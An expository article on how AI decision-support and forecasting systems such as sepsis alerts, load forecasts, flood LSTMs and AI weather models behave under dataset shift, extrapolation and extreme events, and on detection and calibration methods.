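# Testing AI decision-support systems on extreme inputs and demand surges

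## Decision-support systems and the limits of routine testing

A decision-support system is software whose output informs a person's or organisation's decision. Some of these systems forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. Others rank cases, flag the ones that need attention, or give written advice. Many now use machine learning, in which a model learns from past records how inputs relate to outcomes, then applies that relation to new inputs. ONC's *decision support interventions*, a guide to US certification rules for health-record software, defines the "predictive" kind in much the same way.

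Developers and users test AI decision-support systems mostly on data that resemble routine use. The evaluation range is the set of inputs and operating conditions that the test data cover. Heatwaves, epidemics and mass casualty incidents lie at the edge of this range or beyond it, and a wrong forecast or a missed alert can do the most harm during these events.

### From data feed to outcome

Sepsis is organ damage that an infection triggers. It is a leading cause of death among US hospital patients, and because early treatment can save lives, hospitals use software to identify patients who are about to develop it. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, sells one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released the second version in 2022, and by August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, according to the company. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis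 Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

The chain begins with a data feed from the patient's record. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data as inputs to the model's original version. These data can arrive late. During a patient's first hour, the newer version gives erratic scores unless a complete blood count, a common laboratory test, has come back, so the developer advises discarding those scores. At the University of Michigan, the evaluation excluded 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had a usable score. Wong and colleagues point out that how fast a hospital gets its blood counts depends partly on patient volume and laboratory access. A crowded day increases patient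 volume and strains laboratory access.

Every 15 minutes the model gives the record a score between 0 and 100, and a score that reaches a set threshold triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need one of 37, even though each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The median warning time for the cases that the model caught ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four systems.

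After an alert, a nurse or doctor examines the patient and either orders cultures and antibiotics or decides that the alarm is false. The patient's outcome is hard to measure because the study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, which left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The study also did not measure whether the alerts lowered mortality.

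A weather service compares a forecast temperature with a threshold to decide whether to issue a heat warning. A grid operator uses forecast demand to decide which power stations run and how much power each produces (dispatch). In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) emphasize that a forecast in such settings is an input to an action. However, the usual test examines only the model and not the steps that turn its forecast into an action.

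In the United States, much of the testing falls to vendors and hospitals. A 2016 law took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Wong and colleagues write that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

### The held-out test

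The standard way to test a model is to split past data in two, train the model on one part and average its error on the other. Delos Reyes, Capurro and Geard (2026) give a typical example in *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* before going beyond this method. They started from 425,087 emergency department stays at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. They trained three kinds of model on 80% of the prepared records and tested them on the remaining 20%. At each patient's arrival, the models predicted whether the stay would exceed four hours, based on the patient's age, vital signs, complaints, medical history and urgency.

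In symbols, with *n* test cases, the result is

average error = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's output for input *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is what actually happened, and ℓ measures how wrong the output was. Every case carries the same weight. That is sensible for comparing two models on routine work, and it also lets the rare cases vanish.

Overall accuracy can hide failures on extreme inputs. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 cases, 10 of them extreme. A model that gets 9,500 right, including all 10 extreme cases, has an accuracy of 95%. If it failed those 10 and its other results stayed the same, its accuracy would be 94.9%. That difference is unlikely to lead anyone to reject the model, even though it would be wrong in every extreme case. Averaging can hide large forecast errors in the same way. If a demand forecast is off by 2% in 9,990 ordinary hours and by 20% in 10 extreme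 ones, the average error is 2.02%. Reporting the extreme cases separately helps, but ten cases are too few to measure reliability well. A system that fails one extreme case in four will still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

Testing on live patients, as Wong and colleagues did, comes closer to real use but still includes only a limited range of conditions. Emory's data cover August and September 2024, so they don't include a winter wave of respiratory infections.

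Whether a model is scored per hospital stay or per prediction can also determine whether a hospital judges it excellent or close to unusable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares the two methods on the same Epic model. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sepsis case has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without sepsis, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction was counted separately, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

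A further problem with large forecasting models trained on huge public datasets is that their developers often cannot rule out that the test series were in the training data, so a low error may reflect memorization. Zhao and colleagues conclude that held-out evaluation no longer guarantees a test on unseen data for such models. That seems too sweeping for a hospital that tests on its own unpublished records, but it is a fair concern about public benchmarks.

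### Precision, recall and calibration

Accuracy is a poor measure of systems that flag cases, even on ordinary days. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, a program that never raises an alarm is 96% accurate. Recall and precision are more useful. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true events that the system flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true events.

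Precision and recall need to be interpreted in light of how common the event is. In the real Boston test set, 74% of patients stayed longer than four hours, so flagging everybody would have given a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 1. The three models had slightly higher precision, at 0.78 to 0.79, and lower recall, at 0.92 to 0.95.

The Michigan figures show how the measures change when an event becomes more common. After the exclusions, 4.1% of encounters there involved sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the model flagged 60% of encounters with sepsis and 17% of those without it. The right-hand column below shows the calculated results if sepsis became twice as common and both flagging rates stayed the same.

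| Per 1,000 encounters | Sepsis in 4.1% | Sepsis in 8.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 16 | 33 |
| False alarms | 163 | 156 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 13% | 24% |

Recall stays put and precision nearly doubles, so on paper the system has improved. It also misses twice as many patients.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% go on to develop the condition. A model can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance by doubling everyone's risk. This matters wherever someone weighs the probability against a cost, such as an intensive care bed or a reserve power station. (Proper scores, which reward a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities, take calibration into account.)

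### How the data shift

These measurements indicate future performance only if future data resemble the test data. Dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs *x* and outcomes *y* differs between development and use. Its three standard types differ in what changes and what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of an outcome for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, a hospital might begin to admit more patients from nursing homes, each with the same risk as earlier patients with the same readings. Changes in inputs are common. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports them for patients from nursing homes and, at one hospital, after the number of orders for two blood tests changed. The monitoring system found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects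 heart damage. Observing a change in the inputs does not prove covariate shift, because *p*(*y*|*x*) may also have changed.

In label shift, by contrast, the outcome becomes more or less common, while *p*(*x*|*y*), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends this assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. During a wave of pneumonia, more patients have the disease, but their symptoms are much the same as before. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January, it flags 5% of patients.

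A model trained before a disease became more common will understate patients' risk. Under label shift, the odds of disease for a given X-ray grow by the same factor as the odds in the population. If the true rate has risen from 0.1% to 5%, that factor is about 53, and a patient to whom the model still assigns a 1% risk has an actual risk of about 35%.

The assumption also offers a remedy. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not change under label shift, as in the table above, so the share of patients flagged must equal

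recall × *q* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the new rate of disease. Lipton and colleagues solve the general form of this equation for *q* without waiting for a single confirmed diagnosis. The method requires that the training data contain examples of every outcome, so it cannot find a disease that was absent from them.

Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), so that the same input now implies a different probability of the outcome. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off its Epic sepsis model because of spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, since fevers now often came from a virus. The label-shift equation would have made the problem worse, because it assumes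 a fixed false-alarm rate and would have attributed the extra alerts to more sepsis.

Most shift is less dramatic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applies a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 to intensive care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did on patients from 2008–2010. A hospital can monitor such slow drift and retrain the model, but an epidemic or a heatwave may be over before anyone has collected the data needed for retraining.

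### Extreme inputs, surges and attacks

Unusual inputs pose more than one kind of problem. An extreme input is a single case near or beyond the limit of past values, such as a temperature that no weather station in the region has ever recorded. The value itself makes the case difficult, because the model has few or no examples like it.

In a surge, each case may look ordinary even though the number of cases, or their overall severity, has risen relative to the capacity to handle them. Delos Reyes and colleagues put patients from the Boston test set into a simulated emergency department and raised daily arrivals by 20%. The patients' ages, symptoms and histories came from the same records as before, but the median stay rose from 5.8 to 9.1 hours because people had to wait for beds and staff. For a model that uses only patient data, this is a concept shift, because the same input now leads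 to a different outcome. Checking each patient's data for unusual values would not detect it.

An adversarial input is designed to make a system fail. An attacker, or a tester playing that role, typically searches for a small change, within a fixed bound, that does the most damage to the output. A heatwave isn't designed to cause failure, and it makes large changes to more than one input. Zhao and colleagues object to using adversarial perturbations or random noise as stand-ins for real disruption, because neither has a beginning, a peak and an end, and neither carries a fault from one part of a system to the next. Attacks belong in security testing, while extreme inputs and demand surges need their own tests, which often need to combine the two. When Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021, forecasting models with low error on held-out data faced record heating demand while power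 plants froze and sensors failed. The blackout lasted for days and affected millions of people.

### What software engineers mean by a stress test

Software engineers have long used stress testing, in which they push a program past its normal operating limits to find out where it breaks and how it recovers. They might double the number of simultaneous users, take the database offline, or severely limit the program's memory. Then they check whether it crashes or loses data, and whether its error messages make sense.

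A decision-support system needs this kind of test, since a sepsis score that arrives an hour late is of little use. But the test mainly checks availability and error handling, so a wrong answer delivered on time will usually pass. At Michigan in April 2020, for example, the software was running and sending alerts, but the content of those alerts was the problem. To catch such errors, testers must also know what the right answer would have been under the abnormal conditions. Held-out records seldom contain that answer, which is why Zhao and colleagues want tests built from explicit scenarios.

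## What a model predicts beyond the range of its training data

A trained model returns an answer for any input, however far from the training data. A demand model trained on days of up to 35 °C will still produce a forecast for a day of 42 °C, which statisticians call extrapolation. Different kinds of model tend to give similar answers between past data points because they are all constrained by the same records. Beyond the last data point, the answer depends largely on the model's mathematical form, which its developer may have chosen for accuracy on routine data.

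### Electricity load on a 42 °C day

Suppose that above 20 °C a country's true electricity load, in gigawatts (GW), is

load = 40 + 0.1 × (*T* − 20)²

where *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius. The training data stop at 35 °C, where the load is 62.5 GW. At 42 °C the true load is 88.4 GW.

A decision tree divides its training data into regions with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 34 °C. For each region, it forecasts the average outcome of the training cases there. The hottest region has no upper limit, so days of 36 °C, 42 °C and 60 °C all get the same forecast. That forecast is at most 62.5 GW, and it would be about 61 GW if the last region began at 34 °C and the training temperatures were spread evenly. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, but their forecasts also stay constant beyond the last split. A common workaround is to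 fit a straight line first and then fit the trees to its errors.

Many neural networks use piecewise-linear units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The network's forecast is therefore a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. The number of kinks is finite, so as the temperature rises the forecast eventually follows a single straight line. The true curve has a slope of 3 GW per degree at 35 °C. A line continuing at this slope gives 62.5 + 3 × 7 = 83.5 GW at 42 °C.

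That is a favourable case, because the network has to estimate the slope from the training data near 35 °C, where the data end. An error of 0.5 GW per degree in that slope is hard to notice over the last degree of training data, but it shifts the forecast for 42 °C by 3.5 GW. The network may also have kinks between 35 °C and 42 °C, where there are no training data to constrain it.

In other networks, the internal values always stay within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. If the final step is a weighted sum of these values, the forecast cannot exceed a certain maximum, whatever the input. The table uses a maximum of 70 GW for illustration.

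| Form of the model | Forecast at 42 °C | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that repeats the value at 35 °C | 62.5 GW | 25.9 GW |
| Straight line at the final slope | 83.5 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Network with a maximum of 70 GW | 70 GW or less | 18.4 GW or more |

All three models could have almost no error on held-out days below 35 °C, so a routine test would give a grid operator little reason to prefer one over another.

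### River-flow models with a maximum output

The third row has a real counterpart in flood forecasting. Hydrologists often predict river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM). The network processes a year of weather one day at a time and carries internal values, called cell states, from each day to the next. Gates, numbers between 0 and 1, control how much new information enters the cell states, how much old information stays, and how much reaches the output.

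Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, measured the highest flow that such a network can predict. The limit follows from the last two steps of the calculation. Each hidden unit *j* produces

*hⱼ* = *oⱼ* × tanh(*cⱼ*)

where *cⱼ* is the cell state and *oⱼ* is the output gate. The function tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so *hⱼ* stays between −1 and 1 however large the cell state becomes. The network then computes the flow, in scaled units, as *b* + Σ *wⱼhⱼ*, where the bias *b* and the weights *wⱼ* are fixed once training ends. The forecast therefore cannot exceed

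maximum output = *b* + Σ |*wⱼ*|

which it would approach only if every unit were at full strength in the direction that raises the flow.

For networks with 64 hidden units, trained on 196 Swiss river catchments, the limit on predicted flow averaged 73 millimetres per day. (Hydrologists divide a river's flow by the area of its catchment, which allows a direct comparison with rainfall.) The training data contained 66 days above that level, including a flood of 183 millimetres per day in August 2005. So the networks could not reproduce the largest floods in their own training data, let alone larger ones. Those 66 days made up about 0.01% of the training data, and the networks still had the better overall score of the two main models in the study.

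Baste and colleagues then tested how the networks respond to more rain than the records contain. They took 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the rainfall with amounts that the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow forecast was 60 millimetres per day, after 304 millimetres of rain in one day. Even 1,000 millimetres a day for several days did not produce a higher forecast. In the three catchments with the strongest response, rainfall increased by 39% between the 50-year and the 300-year event, while the forecast flow increased by 6%. Hydrologists would normally expect the flow to rise at least in proportion to the rain, because saturated ground absorbs less of it.

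The flattening of tanh explains only part of this. During one-day storms, many cell states were well short of their limit because the input gate kept out much of the new rainfall or the forget gate discarded earlier information. A developer who calculates the network's maximum prediction from its weights may therefore overestimate how high its predictions will go in practice.

One proposed remedy is more varied training data. *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (2024) argues that these networks work best when they learn from many river basins. Baste and colleagues tried this, together with a larger network:

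| Network and training data | Theoretical maximum | Highest forecast in the tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 units, Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Both changes helped, but the highest forecast stayed far below the largest flow in the training data. Giving more weight to the largest errors during training raised the theoretical maximum to about 101 millimetres per day, but it did not raise the forecasts to match, and it lowered overall accuracy.

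A hybrid model did better on the artificial storms. In this model, an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional model that tracks water through snow, soil and groundwater. The flow is calculated from the water balance, so it has no fixed maximum. It increased by 51% in the same three catchments, which is more plausible than 6%, but the true flow is unknown because the storms were artificial. The experiment also changed only the rainfall, not temperature or sunshine.

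The LSTM does better in tests on real floods. *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* reports that LSTMs remained relatively accurate on extreme floods compared with two conventional models. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* reports only a slight advantage for the hybrid design on the most extreme US floods. These results are compatible with the LSTM having a maximum output, because many floods that are extreme for their own river lie below that limit and conventional models also make large errors. The limit matters most for rivers with very high flow per unit of area and for engineers who need to know how a river would respond to a storm larger than any on record.

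### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

A real record-breaking event gives only one chance to test a model, and it may differ from past events in many ways. Researchers can run a more controlled test by removing known extremes from the training data and checking whether the retrained model can forecast them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, applies this test to FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses each forecast as the input for the next. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

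The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, for 1979 to 2015. Because stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, the team removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories. For a control version, the team removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. Two other versions excluded strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the Western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. The team trained five networks on each of these four versions and five on the full data, using different random starting weights, for 25 networks in all.

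The test set held 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which roughly corresponds to Category 5. Networks trained on the full data and networks trained with a random quarter of it removed both forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, so the random removal did little harm.

Networks trained without the strong cyclones failed in a consistent way. When a forecast started from a weak storm, the predicted storm intensified for about a day. Its growth then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the cut-off in the training data, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours, these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. A few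 forecasts for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

The same networks predicted the cyclones' tracks about as well as the others did. They also matched the others on weaker cyclones and on the usual global accuracy scores, so a forecasting service that relied on those scores would not have detected a problem.

The networks' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. These storms did not help, which the paper attributes to their different physics. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms at higher latitudes, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

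Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped the networks forecast intense storms. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones, but with those from the North Atlantic and other basins, correctly forecast that the Western Pacific test storms would intensify. Many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms, these networks performed about as well as those trained on the full data. Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones showed a similar ability in the Atlantic. Both groups were less accurate than the networks trained on the full data, perhaps because they had fewer intense cyclones to learn from.

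After the removal, the networks had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5. A new record usually exceeds the old one by much less, so the experiment does not rule out modest extrapolation. It also covers only one older model and one type of weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and reports improvements over a leading physics-based forecast in several respects. But ordinary training records contain strong cyclones, so we can't infer from that result how the newer models would perform without them.

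### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In the ERA5 reanalysis, the average over a box of 100 by 100 km around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest such average in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

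This looks like successful extrapolation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, propose another explanation. They distinguish two ways in which a model could forecast a local record:

- **Extrapolation** means that the model learns from weaker events at the same place and goes beyond them.
- **Translocation** means that the model learns from events of equal or greater strength elsewhere, provided that the same physical process drives them.

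A type of storm common at middle latitudes caused the Dubai rain, and the training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The local wind and humidity were each within their past ranges. Their combination, a strong northward flow of very moist air, was new for Dubai but had occurred elsewhere in the hemisphere.

The team tested the explanation by training GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in all similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own records unchanged. The forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, which suggests that the model had not relied only on local records. The forecast of winds and pressure stayed accurate, and global scores on 72 test dates hardly changed.

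The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast uses storms elsewhere to predict rain in Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. A cap removes examples of heavy rain and also adds false examples in which very moist, stormy air produces only 30 millimetres. A model that learned this false rule would predict too little rain in Dubai even if it could otherwise extrapolate. Removing the heavy storms and retraining from scratch, as in the cyclone study, would separate the two effects, but retraining GraphCast takes a great deal of computing. Sun and colleagues say that some extrapolation remains possible.

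Their second argument concerns five storms with about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included similar storms with up to 126 millimetres, yet its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60. If a model underestimates events within its training range, claims that it can extrapolate beyond that range need strong evidence. Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing, because networks trained to minimise average error tend to blur small, intense features. This effect can be large, as the third model, FuXi, shows. It forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead, so the lack of local examples cannot explain all of the earlier error.

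A local record may be a weak test of extrapolation, because a model trained on many regions may have seen similar extremes elsewhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes the same point about the label "record-breaking". But if a hospital or grid operator has only its own data, a local record is also a record for the whole training set. How well AI models forecast records in general is in dispute, and *Beyond the record* (2026) challenges the claim that they usually fail.

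*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) provides a possible counterexample. Researchers trained a model to generate rainstorms but withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The model still generated many storms in the withheld range. Because the storms were withheld based on both measures together, the training data may have included long storms and intense storms separately. That would make the task easier than generating a storm longer or more intense than any in the training data.

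A model can also generate extreme events but at the wrong frequency. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model, which they could run long enough to know the true frequency of its heatwaves. The network got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, which should appear several times in the training data. Its short-range forecasts were still good enough to identify which simulations were heading towards a heatwave.

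### Typhoons with sudden turns

An event can be rare without any single value being extreme. Typhoon Khanun in 2023 was weaker than some typhoons that AI models had forecast well, but it made two sharp turns within five days. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Both models started from the European Centre's analysis of current weather.

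| Type of track | Storms, 2020–2024 | Pangu-Weather's average position error relative to the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

An overall average would hide the AI model's weakness on sudden turns. Rarity alone doesn't explain this weakness, because loops were even rarer and the model did well on them. The paper suggests that sudden turns depend on how a typhoon's inner structure interacts with weak surrounding winds, and that AI models represent this fine structure poorly. The disadvantage could be partly chance, since the difference was 9.4% across only 14 storms, although two other AI models gave consistent results.

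### Theories of extrapolation and their assumptions

A piecewise-linear network must eventually follow a straight line, but this fact alone does not say how soon. Keyulu Xu, Mozhi Zhang and colleagues addressed that question in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021). They considered an input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction *v*, so that *x* = *tv* with *t* growing. For a further step *h* in the same direction, they proved that

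*f*(*x* + *hv*) − *f*(*x*) → *βh*

where *f* is the network and *β* is a constant slope for that direction. The remaining deviation from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. The proof assumes a network with two layers, an extremely large number of units, and training in very small steps to minimise squared error. Practical networks are deeper and narrower, but in the paper's experiments their predictions also became nearly linear soon after leaving the training range.

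Extrapolating in a straight line is correct only if the true relation is straight. For that case, the paper proves that the network recovers the correct slope if the training data cover every direction. For curved relations, it suggests building the curve into the inputs or the structure of the model. In the electricity example, a developer could supply *u* = (*T* − 20)² as the input instead of *T*. The load is then a straight line, 40 + 0.1*u*, and extending it to *u* = 484 gives the correct 88.4 GW. The water balance is built into the hybrid river model in a similar way. In both cases, the developer has to know the form of the relation beforehand.

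In *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2024), Kang, Setlur and colleagues report a different pattern, in which a neural network's predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best single prediction that could be made from the training outcomes without seeing the input. For a model trained on squared error, that is the average outcome. If the training temperatures in the electricity example were spread evenly from 20 °C to 35 °C, the average load would be 47.5 GW, so a forecast that moved all the way to the average would be even worse than the tree's.

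Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs activate the network's learned features more weakly, so the output depends mainly on constants learned in training. This tendency depends on that weakening and has exceptions. The linear result concerns inputs in which one quantity grows without limit, as a temperature might. Kang and colleagues worked mostly with images, whose pixel values stay within a fixed range while their content becomes unfamiliar. FourCastNet, when trained without strong cyclones, fits neither pattern neatly, because its forecasts settled near the strongest cyclones in the training data rather than near the average.

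Some recent statistical methods make an explicit assumption about what happens beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2024), in *Engression*, assume that random variation is added to the input before the curve is applied, so the outcome is *g*(*X* + noise), where *X* is the recorded input and *g* always rises or always falls. Suppose the recorded temperature can differ by up to 2 °C from the temperature that actually drives demand. Some days recorded as 35 °C would really have been 37 °C, and their loads reached 68.9 GW. A model of the full spread of loads, not just their average, can use those days to learn the curve up to 37 °C. It can't learn the curve at 42 °C, because the noise adds at most 2 °C. If the variation in load comes from faulty electricity meters instead, the spread contains no information about hotter days.

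In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), Pfister and Bühlmann assume that a curve's rate of change outside the data is no more extreme than inside it, which gives a range of possible answers. In the training data, the slope of the load curve runs from 0 to 3 GW per degree. If it stays within those limits, the load at 42 °C is between 62.5 GW, the tree's forecast, and 83.5 GW, the straight line's. The true load of 88.4 GW is above this range because the slope keeps increasing. Its rate of increase is 0.2 GW per degree squared throughout the training data, and applying the assumption to this rate narrows the range to the correct value, 62.5 + 3 × 7 + 0.1 × 7² = 88.4 GW.

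The second version is better here only because the example's curve keeps its shape. If every air conditioner in the country were running at full power by 38 °C and the load stopped rising, the load at 42 °C would be 72.4 GW, which is within the wider range but 16 GW below the single value. Records that end at 35 °C fit both outcomes equally well. To choose between them, a forecaster needs other information, such as how many air conditioners the country has and how much power they can draw.

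## Confidence, detection of unfamiliar inputs and fallback

A tree model's forecast of 62.5 GW for a 42 °C day looks just like its forecast for a 35 °C day, so a grid operator needs some other sign that the input lies outside the evaluation range. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and users tend to treat a low probability as a warning, but the probability can rise when an input is far from the training data.

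### Confidence far from the training data

A neural network that sorts cases into classes computes a score *fₖ* for each class *k*. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*fₖ*) / Σ exp(*fᵣ*)

The network's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. With two classes, it equals 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the higher score minus the lower one.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in piecewise-linear networks this confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor, every class score eventually follows a straight line, as the load forecast did. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, which is very unlikely after normal training, one score's lead over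 the others grows without limit, and softmax converts that lead into a confidence near 100%.

Suppose a hospital model uses body temperature *T* to decide whether a patient has an infection, and its score for "infection" exceeds its score for "no infection" by 2 × (*T* − 38). The training patients had temperatures of up to 40 °C.

| Body temperature | Lead | Stated probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
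| 39 °C | 2 | 88% |
| 40 °C | 4 | 98.2% |
| 42 °C | 8 | 99.97% |

During a heatwave, a patient at 42 °C may well have heatstroke and no infection. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the figure for 42 °C to 98.2%, but the figure for 40 °C falls to 88%, so the unfamiliar patient still gets the higher probability. Passing low-confidence cases to a doctor doesn't help either, as Hein and colleagues note, because unfamiliar cases like this one have high confidence.

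By contrast, a radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored training points, so its confidence falls to an even split (50% for two classes) when none of those points is close.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and it doesn't specify how far they must grow. Pixel values and real body temperatures have limits, although a sensor fault or a wrong unit can produce almost any number. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to assign equal probability to every class on random noise. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

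### Distance, density and disagreement

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. It doesn't need the true outcome, so it can run before anyone acts on the prediction.

Some detectors measure the distance from a new record to the training records. A nearest-neighbour detector puts all variables on a common scale and finds, say, the average distance to the ten closest records. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for variables that move together. For two variables *x* and *y*, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation *ρ*, its square is

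(*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose temperature and heart rate have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both readings two standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A patient whose temperature is two standard deviations above average but whose heart rate is two below has a distance of 6.3. Checking each reading against its own limits would treat the two patients alike.

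Density models estimate how probable a record is under the training distribution and flag improbable ones. Autoencoders compress a record into a few numbers, reconstruct it, and use the reconstruction error as the novelty score. Density is hard to estimate in the tails, where extreme inputs lie. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of two artificial data points has the higher density. The best model identified the correct point in 78% of pairs drawn from mixtures of normal distributions and 75% when the mixtures had heavy tails, compared with 50% for guessing.

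Another approach is to train several models on different samples of the data, or from different random starting weights, and use the spread of their predictions as the novelty score. In the electricity example, networks whose slopes at 35 °C differ by 0.5 GW per degree would give forecasts 3.5 GW apart at 42 °C, which is a useful warning. An ensemble of trees would give no such warning, because every tree would forecast about 62 GW, far below the true load. Agreement between models that share a mathematical form is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts are accurate.

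### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a model's forecasts, based on the model's errors on past cases it didn't train on. With 99 such calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%, the margin *q* is the 90th smallest absolute error. The interval for a new case is the forecast plus or minus *q*.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability distribution. The new error is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although its intervals will be wide.

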